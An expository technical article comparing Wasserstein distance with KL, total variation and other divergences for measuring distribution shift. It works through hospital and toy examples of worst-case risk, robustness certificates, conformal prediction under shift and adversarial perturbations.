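Arjovsky and colleagues studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces data and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real data. When they trained a standard discriminator as well as possible to separate two normal distributions, its output became flat, with almost no gradient. A "critic" network with a limited slope became roughly linear and kept a usable gradient everywhere. They limited the slope by keeping every critic weight between −0.01 and 0.01, which they call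 "a clearly terrible way" to do it. The paper's image results therefore test a rough approximation of W_1, whereas the result for parallel lines is exact.

The average squared difference between the quantiles of two distributions keeps its gradient when their supports don't match, because on a number line it is exactly W_2². A shift of 5 changes every quantile by 5, and a shift of 6 changes every quantile by 6, so the average squared difference rises from 25 to 36. *Recovering Counterfactual Distributions via Wasserstein GANs* (Liu, 2026) combines data from other regions to estimate what a region's incomes or other outcomes would have been without a policy. The paper wrongly argues that an earlier method, which minimises the squared difference between quantiles, loses its gradient when the supports don't match. Its argument would be correct for a squared difference between densities.

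### Dependence on the ground cost

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions depends on the distance d chosen between inputs, so the same shift can be large under one choice and small under another. For example, if d(x, y) = 1 whenever x and y differ, W_1 equals total variation and cannot exceed 1.

Unlike an f-divergence, Wasserstein distance also changes with the units. Multiplying all the data by a constant c multiplies the distance by |c| (*Ergodicity bounds in the Sliced Wasserstein distance for Schur stable autoregressive processes*, 2025). If the hospital's readings are triglycerides in milligrams per decilitre, the shift caused by the new device has a W_1 of 5. In millimoles per litre, the same shift has a W_1 of about 0.056.

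With several features, rescaling one of them can change which of two shifts is larger. Suppose the model receives both age and reading, and d is the difference in age plus the difference in reading. With age in years, population ageing has a W_1 of 24, of which 14 comes from age and 10 from the readings. A device that adds 20 to every reading has a W_1 of 20, so it is the smaller shift. If only the unit of age changes, from years to decades, the W_1 for population ageing falls to 11.4 and the device becomes the larger shift.

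Standardizing the features removes the dependence on units, but it doesn't make the distance relevant to the task. Liu and Liu point out that two distributions can be far apart in W_p and still have the same best decision, while a small move across a threshold can change the best treatment. They replace the geometric distance with the extra loss from making a decision for x when the truth is y. This measure would have to be redefined for each decision problem.

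A small amount of probability can also dominate the distance if it moves far enough. In the hospital example, moving 1% of the probability to a reading of 600 gives a W_1 of 5, the same as recalibrating every device by 5. W_2 is about 48 for the few extreme readings and still 5 for the recalibration. *Quantifying error in estimates of human brain fiber directions* (2014) explains that when a small share ε of the probability goes to a distant point, W_1 grows in proportion to ε, but W_2 grows in proportion to √ε, which is 10% when ε is 1%.

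Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar (2026) note in *Magnitude Distance* that a single outlier can raise the Wasserstein distance between two datasets without limit. One reading with a misplaced decimal point could therefore outweigh a real change in thousands of others. *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport* (2021) explains that this happens because a coupling must match all of the probability, including that of the outliers.

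One remedy is to cap the ground cost, so that any move longer than a set length counts as a move of that length. In numerical tests in *Inference via robust optimal transportation* (2023), an outlier's effect on the capped distance grew at first, then stayed flat as the outlier moved farther away. But the cap also applies to real shifts. With a cap of 100, a device that adds 500 to each of the four readings and one that adds 5,000 both give a W_1 of 100, and the distance has zero gradient between those two offsets.

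## What can a worst-case test find within each distance?

A worst-case test computes a fixed model's worst-case risk over a ball of radius r around P, here the empirical distribution of the test set. The distributions in the ball determine what the test can find.

### Which distributions belong to each ball

KL and Pearson chi-square have an infinite growth limit, so their balls contain only reweightings of the test records. The most extreme reweighting puts all the probability on one record. With n equally weighted records, its KL divergence is ln n and its chi-square is n − 1. For a test set of four records, these values are 1.39 and 3, and increasing the radius beyond them adds no distributions to the ball.

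Chen and Paschalidis (2020) point out in *Distributionally Robust Learning* that when a sample comes from a continuous distribution, no KL ball around the sample contains that distribution, however large the radius. They suspect that models trained against such a ball perform worse on new data as a result.

A total variation ball of radius r contains every distribution made by taking a share r of the probability from P and putting it anywhere. Kuhn and colleagues relate this ball to Peter Huber's 1964 contamination model, in which a fraction r of the records come from an arbitrary distribution. The restricted version, which requires absolute continuity with respect to P, contains only reweightings of P.

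A Wasserstein ball of radius r contains the distributions, discrete or continuous, that result from moving records, or parts of their probability, as long as the average of the distances moved, each raised to the power p, is at most r^p. A record here is an input together with its label. The usual ground cost is infinite for any change of label, so a moved input keeps its label, and the examples below follow this rule.

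*Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance* (Kido, 2022) considers a state government that wants to decide who should join an employment programme but only has evidence from a trial in another state. Earlier worst-case methods assume absolute continuity, which excludes any earnings that the trial population could not have produced. Kido puts a W_1 ball around the distribution of earnings for each type of person, but lets the mix of types change only by reweighting. On data from welfare-to-work programmes of the early 1980s, the resulting rule did better in the target population than one that assumed people would respond the same way in both places.

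### Four correct answers

Suppose the model correctly classifies all four records in the test set, so its plain error rate is zero. Each record has probability 25%, and their distances from the decision boundary, where the model's prediction changes, are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0.

| Shift model | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| KL or chi-square ball, any radius | 0% |
| Restricted total variation ball, any radius | 0% |
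| Reverse KL ball, radius 0.075 | 7.2% |
| Total variation ball, radius 0.075 | 7.5% |
| Each record may move up to 0.15 | 25% |
| W_2 ball, radius 0.075 | 32.8% |
| W_1 ball, radius 0.075 | 50% |

The zeros have a simple cause. A reweighting of four correct answers is still made up of correct answers.

The unrestricted total variation ball gives a worst-case error of 7.5% if the model misclassifies any input, because 7.5% of the probability can move to that input. The result would be the same if all four records lay 100 units from the boundary. Reverse KL also has a finite growth limit and needs the same condition. Moving a share m of the probability to a new input makes KL(P‖Q) equal to −ln(1 − m), so a radius of 0.075 allows a share of 1 − e^(−0.075), or 7.2%.

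For W_1, moving the nearest record across the boundary adds 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 to the distance, and moving the second adds 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. The total is 0.075, which is exactly the radius. The worst-case error reaches 75% at a radius of 0.2 and 100% at 0.45, rising linearly in between, so a plot of error against radius shows how much of the data lies close to the boundary.

A limit on each record is stricter. If no record may move more than 0.15, only the first can cross the boundary. W_1 limits the average move, so the whole allowance can go to the first two records while the two distant ones stay in place. W_2 falls between these rules because it limits the average squared move. Moving the first record across uses 0.0025 of an allowance of 0.075², or 0.005625, and the remainder is enough to move a little under a third of the second record's weight.

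### The dual formulas

No one can try every distribution in a ball. Duality replaces the search with a minimisation over a single number. For KL, Ganguly and Křetínský (2026) use the following formula in *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, written here with the radius r:

worst-case risk = the infimum over t > 0 of [ln(average of e^(t · loss) under P) + r] / t

The formula averages only over P, so it doesn't include the loss on a new input. For the four correct answers, every loss is zero, so the exponential is 1 and its logarithm is zero. The only remaining term is r/t, which falls to zero as t grows.

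If the model does make mistakes, the best t also gives the worst distribution, in which each record's weight is proportional to e^(t · loss). For a model with a 5% error rate and a KL radius of 0.1, the best t is about 1.38, so each wrong answer counts about four times as much as each right one, and the error rate rises to about 17%.

The Wasserstein formula does include new inputs:

worst-case risk = the infimum over λ ≥ 0 of [λ · r^p + average under P of the highest value of (loss at z − λ · d(x, z)^p)]

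For each record x, we maximize the loss minus a penalty for movement over every input z, keeping x's label. λ sets the size of the penalty. In the four-record example with p = 1, crossing the boundary raises the loss by 1 and incurs a penalty of λ times the distance. At λ = 3, the first two records contribute 0.7 and 0.4, and the other two contribute nothing because the penalty for crossing would exceed the increase in loss. The average is 0.275, and adding 3 × 0.075 gives 0.5, or 50%. Every λ between 2 and 5 gives the same result, and any other λ gives a higher one.

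Under the 0–1 loss, the worst-case error within total variation distance r is the plain error plus r, capped at 100%, provided that the model gets some input wrong.

The worst-case error of zero for KL depends on P being the sample itself. Chen and Paschalidis mention work that first smooths the sample with a kernel density estimate, which spreads each record into a small bell curve. If the four curves have a standard deviation of 0.1 in the direction of the boundary, about 4.5% of the smoothed probability lies on the wrong side. A KL ball of radius 0.075 then has a worst-case error of 14.6%. But choosing the width of the curves requires a judgement about which inputs are close to one another, so smoothing P introduces a distance between inputs.

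### When the worst case only repeats the error rate

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that, under the 0–1 loss, ranking models by their worst-case error over an f-divergence ball gives the same order as ranking them by their ordinary error rates. Using the ball to compare classifiers that make mistakes therefore seems pointless.

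This is because the 0–1 loss has only two values. For a given total weight on the wrong answers, the divergence is smallest when all their weights are raised by one factor and all the weights of the right answers are lowered by another. The worst-case error therefore depends only on the original error rate and rises with it, so the order of the error rates can't change. At a KL radius of 0.1, error rates of 1%, 5% and 10% become about 8%, 17% and 26%.

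The theorem applies to the 0–1 loss, balls of reweightings, and models whose worst-case risk is below 1. At a KL radius of 3, a model with a 5% error rate already has a worst-case risk of 1, because putting all the probability on its mistakes gives a KL divergence of only ln 20, just under 3. Any model with a higher error rate also has a worst-case risk of 1. Arjovsky restates the theorem without the condition on worst-case risk. He concludes that no method can improve on ordinary training under this kind of assumption, and attributes this to the ball being "too wide".

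Training normally uses a smoother loss than the 0–1 loss, but Hu and colleagues found that this helps little. With unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the classifier, worst-case training can produce the same predictions as ordinary training. With a finite binary training set, any solution it reaches also solves ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalizes large errors more and mostly makes the classifier sensitive to outliers. In regression, where training and testing usually use the same loss, the steeper loss may make the model more robust.

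They restrict the reweighting so that the theorem no longer holds. The user sorts the records into groups by class, by subcategory, or by the time and place of collection, and only the groups' shares may change. Suppose two groups each make up half of the data. Model A has a 10% error rate in both, while model B has 0% in one and 16% in the other, so B has the lower overall error rate, at 8%.

| Shift model, KL radius 0.1 | Model A | Model B |
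|---|---|---|
| No shift | 10% | 8% |
| Any reweighting of records | 25.7% | 22.5% |
| Reweighting of the two groups only | 10% | 11.5% |

The last row reverses the order because the weaker group's share can rise to 72%, which raises only B's error. In Hu and colleagues' formula for chi-square balls of modest radius r, the worst-case error over groups is the plain error plus √r times the standard deviation of the groups' error rates. At r = 0.1, this gives 10% for A and 10.5% for B.

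They tested the idea with linear classifiers on eight datasets, using a KL radius of 0.5. On Adult, a census dataset, ordinary training gave a 15.3% error rate, which rose to 30.4% under the worst change in class proportions. Training against all reweightings barely changed either figure. Training against changes in class proportions raised the plain error to 18.7% but cut the worst-case error to 19.1%. On a satellite-image dataset, the same training raised the plain error from 25.2% to 32.2% and left the worst-case error unchanged at just under 40%.

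The theorem doesn't extend to Wasserstein balls, where worst-case error also depends on how far each record lies from the boundary. The model with four correct answers has lower plain error, and lower worst-case error in every small KL ball, than a model that gets one of the four wrong but has the other three records 1.0 from its boundary. In a W_1 ball of radius 0.075, though, the first model's worst-case error is 50%, while the second's is 25% + 7.5% = 32.5%.

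### A catastrophe with zero probability

Ganguly and Křetínský study agents that choose actions before they fully know their environment. In one example, an action can lead to five states, each with a numerical value. The worst state, a catastrophe, has probability zero under P. They compute the lowest expected value in each ball of radius 0.25.

| Shift model | Lowest expected value | Probability of the catastrophe |
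|---|---|---|
| P itself | +57.5 | 0 |
| KL ball | −3.4 | 0 |
| Total variation ball | −217.5 | 0.25 |
| W_1 ball | −345.0 | 0.40 |

The worst case in the KL ball lowers the value by about 61, entirely by reweighting the four ordinary states. Ganguly and Křetínský write that "only Wasserstein reaches the catastrophe", but by their own figures, the worst case under total variation also puts a quarter of the probability there. The example is good evidence against using KL when the outcome that matters has zero probability under P, but not for choosing Wasserstein distance over total variation.

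The KL result also depends on the zero being exact. In a version of the example with only two states, one good and one catastrophic, a KL ball of radius 0.25 lets the probability of the catastrophe rise to 2.7% if P gives it one in a million, and to 14% if P gives it one in a hundred. The probability stays at zero only if P gives it exactly zero, and a zero in a finite test set may only mean that nobody has recorded the event yet.

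The gap between −217.5 and −345 is not very informative, because the two radii measure different things. A total variation radius of 0.25 limits the share of the probability that can move, while a W_1 radius of 0.25 limits the distance moved, averaged over all the probability, in whatever units the user chose for the state space. The worst case in the W_1 ball moves 0.40 of the probability onto the catastrophe, so those moves average at most 0.25/0.40 = 0.625 units. If all the states had been at least one unit apart, the W_1 ball would have fitted inside the total variation ball, and its result could not have been worse.

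Ganguly and Křetínský show that, for two states a distance D apart, the probability of the catastrophe can rise by at most r/D within a Wasserstein ball of radius r. With a radius of 0.25, the limit is 50 percentage points if D is 0.5, 25 if D is 1, and 2.5 if D is 10. Total variation allows 25 in every case. The same radius also allows different shifts under different f-divergences. At a radius of 0.1, a 5% error rate can rise to about 17% in a KL ball and about 12% in a chi-square ball.

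A fairer comparison makes each ball just large enough to include the same known shift. The hospital's two shifts can serve as the known shifts, with a model that receives only the reading and flags anything above 104. Its error rate under P is 20%.

| Known shift | Actual error | Smallest KL ball | Smallest total variation ball | Smallest W_1 ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population ages | 30% | 64% (radius 0.46) | 60% (radius 0.4) | none |
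| Device adds 5 | 50% | none | 100% (radius 1) | 77% (radius 5) |

No KL ball contains the new-device shift, and no Wasserstein ball contains the aging shift if labels can't change. Aging raises the share of ill patients from 10% to 40%, and moving readings can't change that share. (The W_1 of 10 for this shift compared only the readings.) To include the shift, the evaluator would have to assign a finite distance between different labels, and the ball would then also contain distributions with wrong diagnoses.

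Arjovsky gives a similar example with images, in which a classifier learns to recognize cows from photographs taken mostly on grass, and the test set has many more cows on beaches. Because beach and grass pictures differ in most of their pixels, this change in their proportions lies far outside any small Wasserstein ball.

When a ball contains the shift, its worst-case error is well above the actual error. The KL figure of 64% comes from giving nearly two thirds of the probability to record C, the one the model gets wrong, which no real ageing of the population would do. The 77% figure comes from moving healthy patients' readings just over the threshold and leaving the other readings unchanged, which would be an unusual device fault.

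### Are Wasserstein balls too pessimistic about tails?

Under the 0–1 loss, a record can add at most its own share to the risk, however far it moves. Insurance claims and trading losses have no such limit. For these losses, Deo (2025) argues in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* that Wasserstein balls can be far too conservative when the quantity of interest is the tail average (conditional value-at-risk), the mean of the worst share β of losses.

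Moving a share β of the probability by a distance s uses β · s^p of an allowance of r^p, so s can be as large as r/β^(1/p). Rarer losses can therefore move farther. The worst distribution shifts the entire upper tail by this maximum distance and leaves the ordinary losses unchanged.

Suppose losses follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. The worst 0.1% of them average 7.9. In a W_1 ball of radius 0.1, the overall mean can rise only to 1.1, but the tail average can rise to 107.9. In a W_2 ball of the same radius, the tail average can reach 11.1. If no single loss may move by more than 0.1, it can reach only 8.0. Much of the pessimism therefore comes from choosing p = 1.

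f-divergences have the same problem in a different place. For the exponential example, Deo's results imply that a chi-square ball roughly doubles the tail average as β becomes small, which is mild beside the growth under W_1. The comparison is less clear for heavy tails. If the probability of a loss above x falls like 1/x³, the tail average grows like β^(−1/3) under P, β^(−1/2) in a W_2 ball, β^(−2/3) in a chi-square ball and β^(−1) in a W_1 ball. The KL ball is the worst of all here. At any positive radius it contains distributions with an infinite mean, so the worst-case tail average is infinite. The charge against Wasserstein balls is thus strongest for light tails. In this heavy-tailed example W_2 is less pessimistic than either KL or chi-square, but the order of W_2 and chi-square depends on how heavy the tail is. If the probability falls like 1/x⁵ instead, the tail average grows like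 β^(−1/2) in a W_2 ball and only like β^(−2/5) in a chi-square ball.

These rates also depend on the radius staying fixed as β shrinks. An evaluator could reduce the radius for rarer losses, but Deo objects that the right reduction depends on the tail, which is uncertain. Deo instead proposes an f-divergence ball centred on a distribution whose tail is extrapolated from less extreme losses, with a function f that grows faster than any power of t. In tests on Danish fire insurance claims and stock-market data, its worst cases were much less conservative than those of the standard balls and didn't understate the risk. However, such a divergence has an infinite growth limit, so no distribution in the ball can give positive probability to losses that have zero probability under the central distribution. The method can cover losses larger than any on record only because the extrapolated tail already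 gives them some probability.

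## Does a small distance guarantee a small change in error?

An evaluator has to compute the exact worst case separately for each model, but an inequality that bounds the change in average loss in terms of a distance can cover many models at once. Total variation and W_1 each have such an inequality, but the two inequalities apply to different kinds of loss.

### Two guarantees

If the total variation between P and Q is at most ε, the average of any loss between 0 and 1 changes by at most ε, because such a loss is one of the test functions allowed in the test-function formula for total variation. This includes the 0–1 loss, so any model's error rate changes by at most ε.

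A small W_1 distance guarantees a small change in average loss only if the loss changes gradually from one record to another. If the losses at any two records x and y differ by at most L · d(x, y), and W_1 is at most ε, then the average loss changes by at most Lε. This follows from Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, because the loss divided by L is a valid test function.

The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 4* (2024), from a course on trustworthy machine learning, derives both inequalities. (Its definition of total variation omits the usual factor of ½, so its total variation penalty is twice as large as necessary.) In the slides, the Wasserstein bound covers shifts without overlap but requires a limit on the loss's slope. Training that flattens the loss lowers this bound, because the penalty depends on the model through L, though not through W_1. The slides instead claim that the penalty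 doesn't depend on the model, which would make the bound useless for training.

KL divergence has a guarantee too, through Pinsker's inequality: total variation is at most √(KL/2). For the proof, let A be the set of inputs that are more common under Q, with probability a under P and b under Q, so that total variation is b − a. Merging all inputs into two groups, A and the rest, can't raise KL, so

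KL(Q‖P) ≥ b ln(b/a) + (1 − b) ln((1 − b)/(1 − a))

The right-hand side and its slope in b are zero at b = a. The second derivative in b, 1/(b(1 − b)), is at least 4, so the right-hand side is at least 2(b − a)².

By Pinsker's inequality, a KL of 0.1 limits the change in error to 22 percentage points. A model with a 5% error rate could then reach 27% under this bound, while the exact worst case is about 17%. Above a KL of 2, the inequality gives no information. Because total variation is symmetric, the inequality holds for KL in either direction, which is useful under a support shift, when one direction can be infinite and the other finite. If the hospital replaces half of its devices, KL(Q‖P) is infinite, but KL(P‖Q) is 0.69 and limits the change to 59 points. Using total variation directly limits it to 50 points.

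### The error rate has no slope limit

The 0–1 loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the model's threshold, so in general no finite L works for it. Suppose one class sits at −0.01 and the other at +0.01, and a model separates them perfectly with a threshold at 0. If every input moves by 0.02 to the other side of the threshold and keeps its label, the Wasserstein distance is only 0.02, but the error rate goes from 0 to 100%. Total variation is 1, so its guarantee allows a change of 100 percentage points, which is correct but rules nothing out.

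The result is the same if the gap shrinks to a millionth. A Wasserstein distance above zero, however small, does not by itself limit the change in error rate. The distance must also compare whole records, including labels. If the two classes are equally common, they have swapped places, so any distance between the inputs alone is zero.

A useful guarantee for the error rate has to take account of how much data lies near the threshold. Replace the 0–1 loss with a ramp, which is 1 for every wrong answer and falls steadily from 1 at the threshold to 0 at a distance m on the correct side. The ramp is never below the 0–1 loss, and its slope is at most 1/m, so

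error under Q ≤ average ramp loss under P + W_1/m

In the two-class example with m = 0.01, the ramp loss under P is zero, so a shift with a W_1 of 0.001 can raise the error rate to at most 10%. For a W_1 of 0.02, the bound is 200% and gives no information. The bound is the dual formula for the worst-case risk with λ = 1/m, so the best choice of m gives the exact worst case.

### Comparing the distances

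Total variation can also be small when Wasserstein distance is large. Moving 1% of the hospital's readings to 600 gives the same W_1 as the new device but a total variation of only 0.01, so it can change the error rate by at most one percentage point, while the device raises it by 30.

If no two inputs are more than D apart, W_1 is at most D times the total variation, as shown earlier, so a small total variation makes W_1 small relative to D. For 64 by 64 colour images, D is about 111, so W_1 can still be as large as 1.1 when the total variation is 0.01.

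The reverse inequality, which bounds total variation by W_1, requires a minimum distance between different inputs. If they are always at least δ apart, each unit of probability moved adds at least δ to W_1, so total variation is at most W_1/δ. For whole-number readings from 0 to 1,000, δ is 1 and the largest distance D is 1,000, so W_1 is at least the total variation and at most 1,000 times it. For continuous inputs, δ is zero, and total variation can be 1 even when W_1 is tiny.

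A finite Wasserstein distance is therefore informative about the loss only if the evaluator also knows how steep the loss is or how much data lies near the threshold. In the two-class example, the distance of 0.02 correctly measures how far the data moved, but it predicts the error rate no better than a total variation of 1 does.

### Two certificates from 2022

A certificate is a guaranteed limit on a model's risk for every test distribution within a stated distance of P. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) bases its certificate on the Hellinger distance H, scaled to run from 0 to 1. H² is half the squared Hellinger divergence in the earlier table. The certificate assumes only that the loss is bounded. It uses the loss's mean and variance under P and treats the model as a black box.

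For the 0–1 loss, their formula simplifies to

certified error = sin²(φ + θ)

where sin²φ is the error rate under P and cos θ = 1 − ρ² for a radius ρ. Once φ + θ reaches 90 degrees, the certificate is empty. The table compares it, for a model with a 5% error rate, with the limit obtained by first converting the radius to total variation, which is at most sin θ.

| Hellinger radius | Certified error | Limit through total variation |
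|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.9% | 19.1% |
| 0.3 | 36.9% | 46.5% |
| 0.5 | 66.0% | 71.1% |

The certificate can be informative under a support shift. Weber and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 in green and 5 to 9 in red, and then mixed in digits with the colours reversed. The reversed digits were new inputs, so KL(Q‖P) was infinite for any mixture. But if a share s of the digits has reversed colours, H² is 1 − √(1 − s), and the certified error for a classifier with no errors under P is s, apart from sampling error. A classifier that judges by colour alone makes errors on a share s, so the certificate can't be improved.

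They also computed certificates for EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, on ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 object classes. These were the first non-trivial certificates at that scale. Earlier Wasserstein certificates needed a limit on the slope of the loss or of its gradient, and that limit is hard to compute for large networks and often enormous.

The two approaches were compared by shifting two normally distributed classes by a fixed distance. The classes had a standard deviation of 1 and centres at −2 and +2 along one axis. The Wasserstein certificates became looser as the network grew, while the Hellinger certificate hardly depended on the network's size. However, the Hellinger certificate can be far above the actual error. With a threshold halfway between the original class centres, a shift of 1 raises the error from 2.3% to 8.0%, but the certificate's upper bound is 36%.

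The comparison also depends on the standard deviation. If it were 0.1, the same shift would bring H within two millionths of 1 and make the certificate vacuous, although almost no data would cross the threshold. The exact worst case in a W_2 ball of radius 1 would be about 28%.

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) uses Wasserstein distance without assuming anything about the model's slope. Instead, its method adds random noise to every input before passing it to the model. If two inputs are close, their noisy versions have similar distributions, so the model's average accuracy on them is similar too.

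The proof uses both kinds of distance. Let ψ(d) be an upper limit on the total variation between the noisy versions of two inputs a distance d apart. If labels again can't change, the total variation guarantee implies that accuracy averaged over the noise differs by at most ψ(d) between the two inputs in each pair of the coupling. If ψ is also concave, averaging over the coupling limits the change in accuracy to at most ψ(W_1). For normal noise with standard deviation σ, ψ(d) is erf(d/(2√2σ)), where erf is the Gauss error function.

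Noise turns the jump at the threshold into a slope, but it also causes errors of its own, as the two-class example shows.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Accuracy before the shift | Accuracy after the shift | Largest drop the certificate allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | no limit below 100 points |
| 0.01 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 68.3 points |
| 0.1 | 54.0% | 46.0% | 8.0 points |

The certificate is exact in every row. At the highest noise level, it guarantees a drop of at most 8 points, but the model is hardly better than guessing even before the shift.

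Kumar and colleagues avoided much of this problem by adding noise only in the direction of the expected shift. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, they certified 87.9% accuracy against changes in hue and 87.1% against changes in colour balance, both at any Wasserstein distance. For hue, they rotated the colours of each image by a random angle. An image and a hue-shifted copy of it then have the same noisy distribution, so ψ is zero. But their ground cost is infinite between images that aren't hue-shifted copies of each other, so the 87.9% figure doesn't cover blur or a new camera.

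They reject KL and total variation as unsuitable for inputs outside the training data, although their own proof depends on total variation.

### Conformal prediction under shift

Conformal prediction replaces a single prediction with a set of answers that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For a model that predicts a number, the set contains every answer within τ of the prediction, where τ is a value that 90% of the model's absolute errors on calibration records don't exceed. If the data shift, the sets may contain the true answer more or less often than intended, and the difference is the coverage gap. A record goes from covered to uncovered as soon as its error exceeds τ, just as the 0–1 loss jumps at a threshold.

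*Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) handles the jump by assuming that the calibration errors have a density of at most B. It bounds the coverage gap by √(2B · W_1), where W_1 is the distance between the distributions of the model's errors before and after the shift. The bound can again be derived by replacing the jump with a ramp, here of width w. The replacement adds at most Bw/2 under P, because the density limit caps the share of errors near τ, and the shift adds at most W_1/w. The width that minimizes the sum makes the two terms equal, which gives √(2B · W_1). The two-class example shows why the assumption matters, since all of its probability sits at two points and no finite B can bound its density.

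They prefer this bound to one based on total variation, which ignores where the distributions differ. In their example, the calibration errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One shift moves the largest 5% of errors to between 0.90 and 0.95. Another moves the largest 4% to between 0 and 0.04.

| Shift | Total variation | W_1 | Largest coverage gap | Wasserstein bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of errors move a little | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.071 |
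| 4% of errors move far | 0.04 | 0.0384 | 0.04 | 0.277 |

Total variation equals the largest coverage gap in both rows, so it gives the better guarantee here. W_1 equals the average gap over all values of τ. This average is much larger for the second shift. The choice therefore depends on whether one wants a guarantee at a single level or a measure of typical coverage. Xu and colleagues compared the two distances on six datasets, including traffic speeds and the spread of epidemics, and found that W_1 followed the average gap more closely on five. They averaged the gap over levels from 10% to 90%, which favours W_1.

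Their training method penalizes W_1 between error distributions. It reduced the average coverage gap to 3.2% and produced prediction sets 37% smaller than those of a worst-case method, though larger than those of ordinary conformal prediction. But it also weights the calibration records by a density ratio, so it can't correct for inputs outside the support of the calibration data. The experiments avoided this problem because the test data came from mixtures of the training distributions.

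### Smoothness in two bounds from 2026

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. *Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) studies it for a simplified transformer (the type of network behind language models) with linear attention. Each task is a linear regression with d coefficients, and the distribution of the coefficients may shift by up to ρ in W_2. The paper's bound on the increase in risk has a term proportional to ρ√(d/m), where m is the size of an attention head, and another proportional to ρ²/√N, where N is the number of examples. They conclude that the largest safe shift grows like √m.

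That conclusion rests on a smoothness assumption. The proof bounds the gradient of the loss with respect to the coefficients by a constant times √(d/m). The lemma cited for this bound doesn't contain m, and the model it describes performs ridge regression, whose predictions don't depend on m. The gradient of the squared loss also grows without limit as the coefficients grow. Zhang and colleagues report checking the key derivations in Lean, a proof assistant, but this doesn't justify the smoothness assumption.

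In the paper's synthetic experiments, the safe radius grew roughly like m^0.45. The paper also reports tests of 21 real language models, with labels flipped in the prompt. It acknowledges that label flipping isn't a W_2 shift. The correlation of 0.90 between a model's ordinary accuracy and its robustness also suggests that general ability explains much of the result.

Luo, Chada and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift*, make no smoothness assumption about the data. To remove noise, a diffusion model uses the score, which is the gradient of the log density. Two distributions can be close in Wasserstein distance and have very different scores, or no densities at all. Adding normal noise for a time t, however, gives both of them smooth densities, and

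KL(Q_t‖P_t) ≤ W_2(P, Q)² / (e^t − 1)

where P_t and Q_t are the noisy distributions. For a W_2 of 0.1, the limit on KL is 0.095 at t = 0.1 and about 1 at t = 0.01. By Pinsker's inequality, any loss between 0 and 1 on the noisy data then changes by at most 0.22 and 0.71 respectively. As t approaches zero the bound becomes infinite, as it must, because KL between the original distributions may be infinite.

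Luo and colleagues also prove that the error caused by the shift is unavoidable. For short noising times and small enough shifts, any method that learns only from P has an error of at least a constant times W_2²/t for some Q in the ball. More training data reduces the error in learning P, but not the error caused by the shift. Their finite-sample result for learning P assumes bounded data.

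## Which changes to features count as small in Wasserstein distance?

Wasserstein distance is small when inputs move only a short way under the chosen ground cost. It is therefore best suited to adversarial examples, such as a photograph altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the class that a model predicts.

### An attack on each input is a shift in W_∞

Suppose an attacker may move each input by at most ε but can't change its label. For images, evaluators usually measure the move by the largest change in any colour value, or by Euclidean distance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1, and a common limit on the largest change is 8/255, about 3% of the range.

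Pairing each record with its altered version gives a coupling that moves no record farther than ε, so W_p between the original data P and the attacked data Q is at most ε for every p. W_∞, the limit of W_p as p grows, matches the attack most closely. It is the smallest distance s for which some coupling moves no probability mass farther than s, so it is also at most ε.

The ground cost is again infinite between points with different labels, which assumes that moving an input by ε never changes its correct label. Erasing a few strokes can turn a handwritten 8 into a 3, but the altered image would still have the label 8 in the ball.

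KL(Q‖P) is infinite if any altered image is missing from the original test set, and it is often infinite even when P is a smooth population distribution. Suppose the hospital's readings follow a bell curve and an attacker may raise any healthy patient's reading by up to 5. To cross the model's threshold of 104, the attacker can raise every healthy reading between 99 and 104 to the same value just above 104. That value then has positive probability under Q but zero probability under P, because a bell curve gives any single value probability zero. KL is therefore infinite, while W_∞ is about 5.

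Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, proved that testing against such attacks is equivalent to worst-case testing over a W_∞ ball of radius ε. The adversarial risk is the average of the highest loss within ε of each record. Moving every record to its worst nearby point produces a distribution inside the ball, so the worst-case risk is at least the adversarial risk. Every distribution in the ball also has a coupling that moves no record more than ε, so no record's loss can exceed the highest loss within ε of it, and the worst-case risk is at most the adversarial risk.

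The proof assumes that the highest nearby loss has a well-defined average. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) shows that this can fail. A model's decision region may be a Borel set, the kind that normally has a well-defined probability, while the set of all points within ε of it is not. The paper proves the equality for the 0–1 loss and any Borel decision region, after a standard extension of the probability measure. For more general losses, a condition weaker than Borel measurability is enough. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) gives a simpler version for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values. Ordinary neural networks meet these conditions, so the exceptions are mainly of theoretical interest.

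Even a small W_∞ shift can make accurate classification impossible. For two equally common classes, the lowest possible adversarial error is ½(1 − D), according to earlier results that Pydi and Jog extend to classes of unequal frequency. D is the smallest probability, over all couplings of the two classes' inputs, that a coupled pair lies more than 2ε apart. At ε = 0, D is the total variation between the classes. If the classes sit at −0.01 and +0.01, as in the earlier example, D is 1 when ε is below 0.01 and 0 otherwise, so the lowest possible error jumps from 0 to 50% at ε = 0.01.

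### A limit on each input or on the average

W_1 and W_2 limit only the average move, so an attacker can move some records farther than the limit by moving others less, as the four-record example showed. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on its original inputs, and the distances from those inputs to the nearest point where it errs are spread evenly between 0 and 5ε.

| Ball of radius ε | Farthest input the attacker can push into error | Worst-case error |
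|---|---|---|
| W_∞ | ε | 20% |
| W_2 | 2.5ε | 49% |
| W_1 | 3.2ε | 63% |

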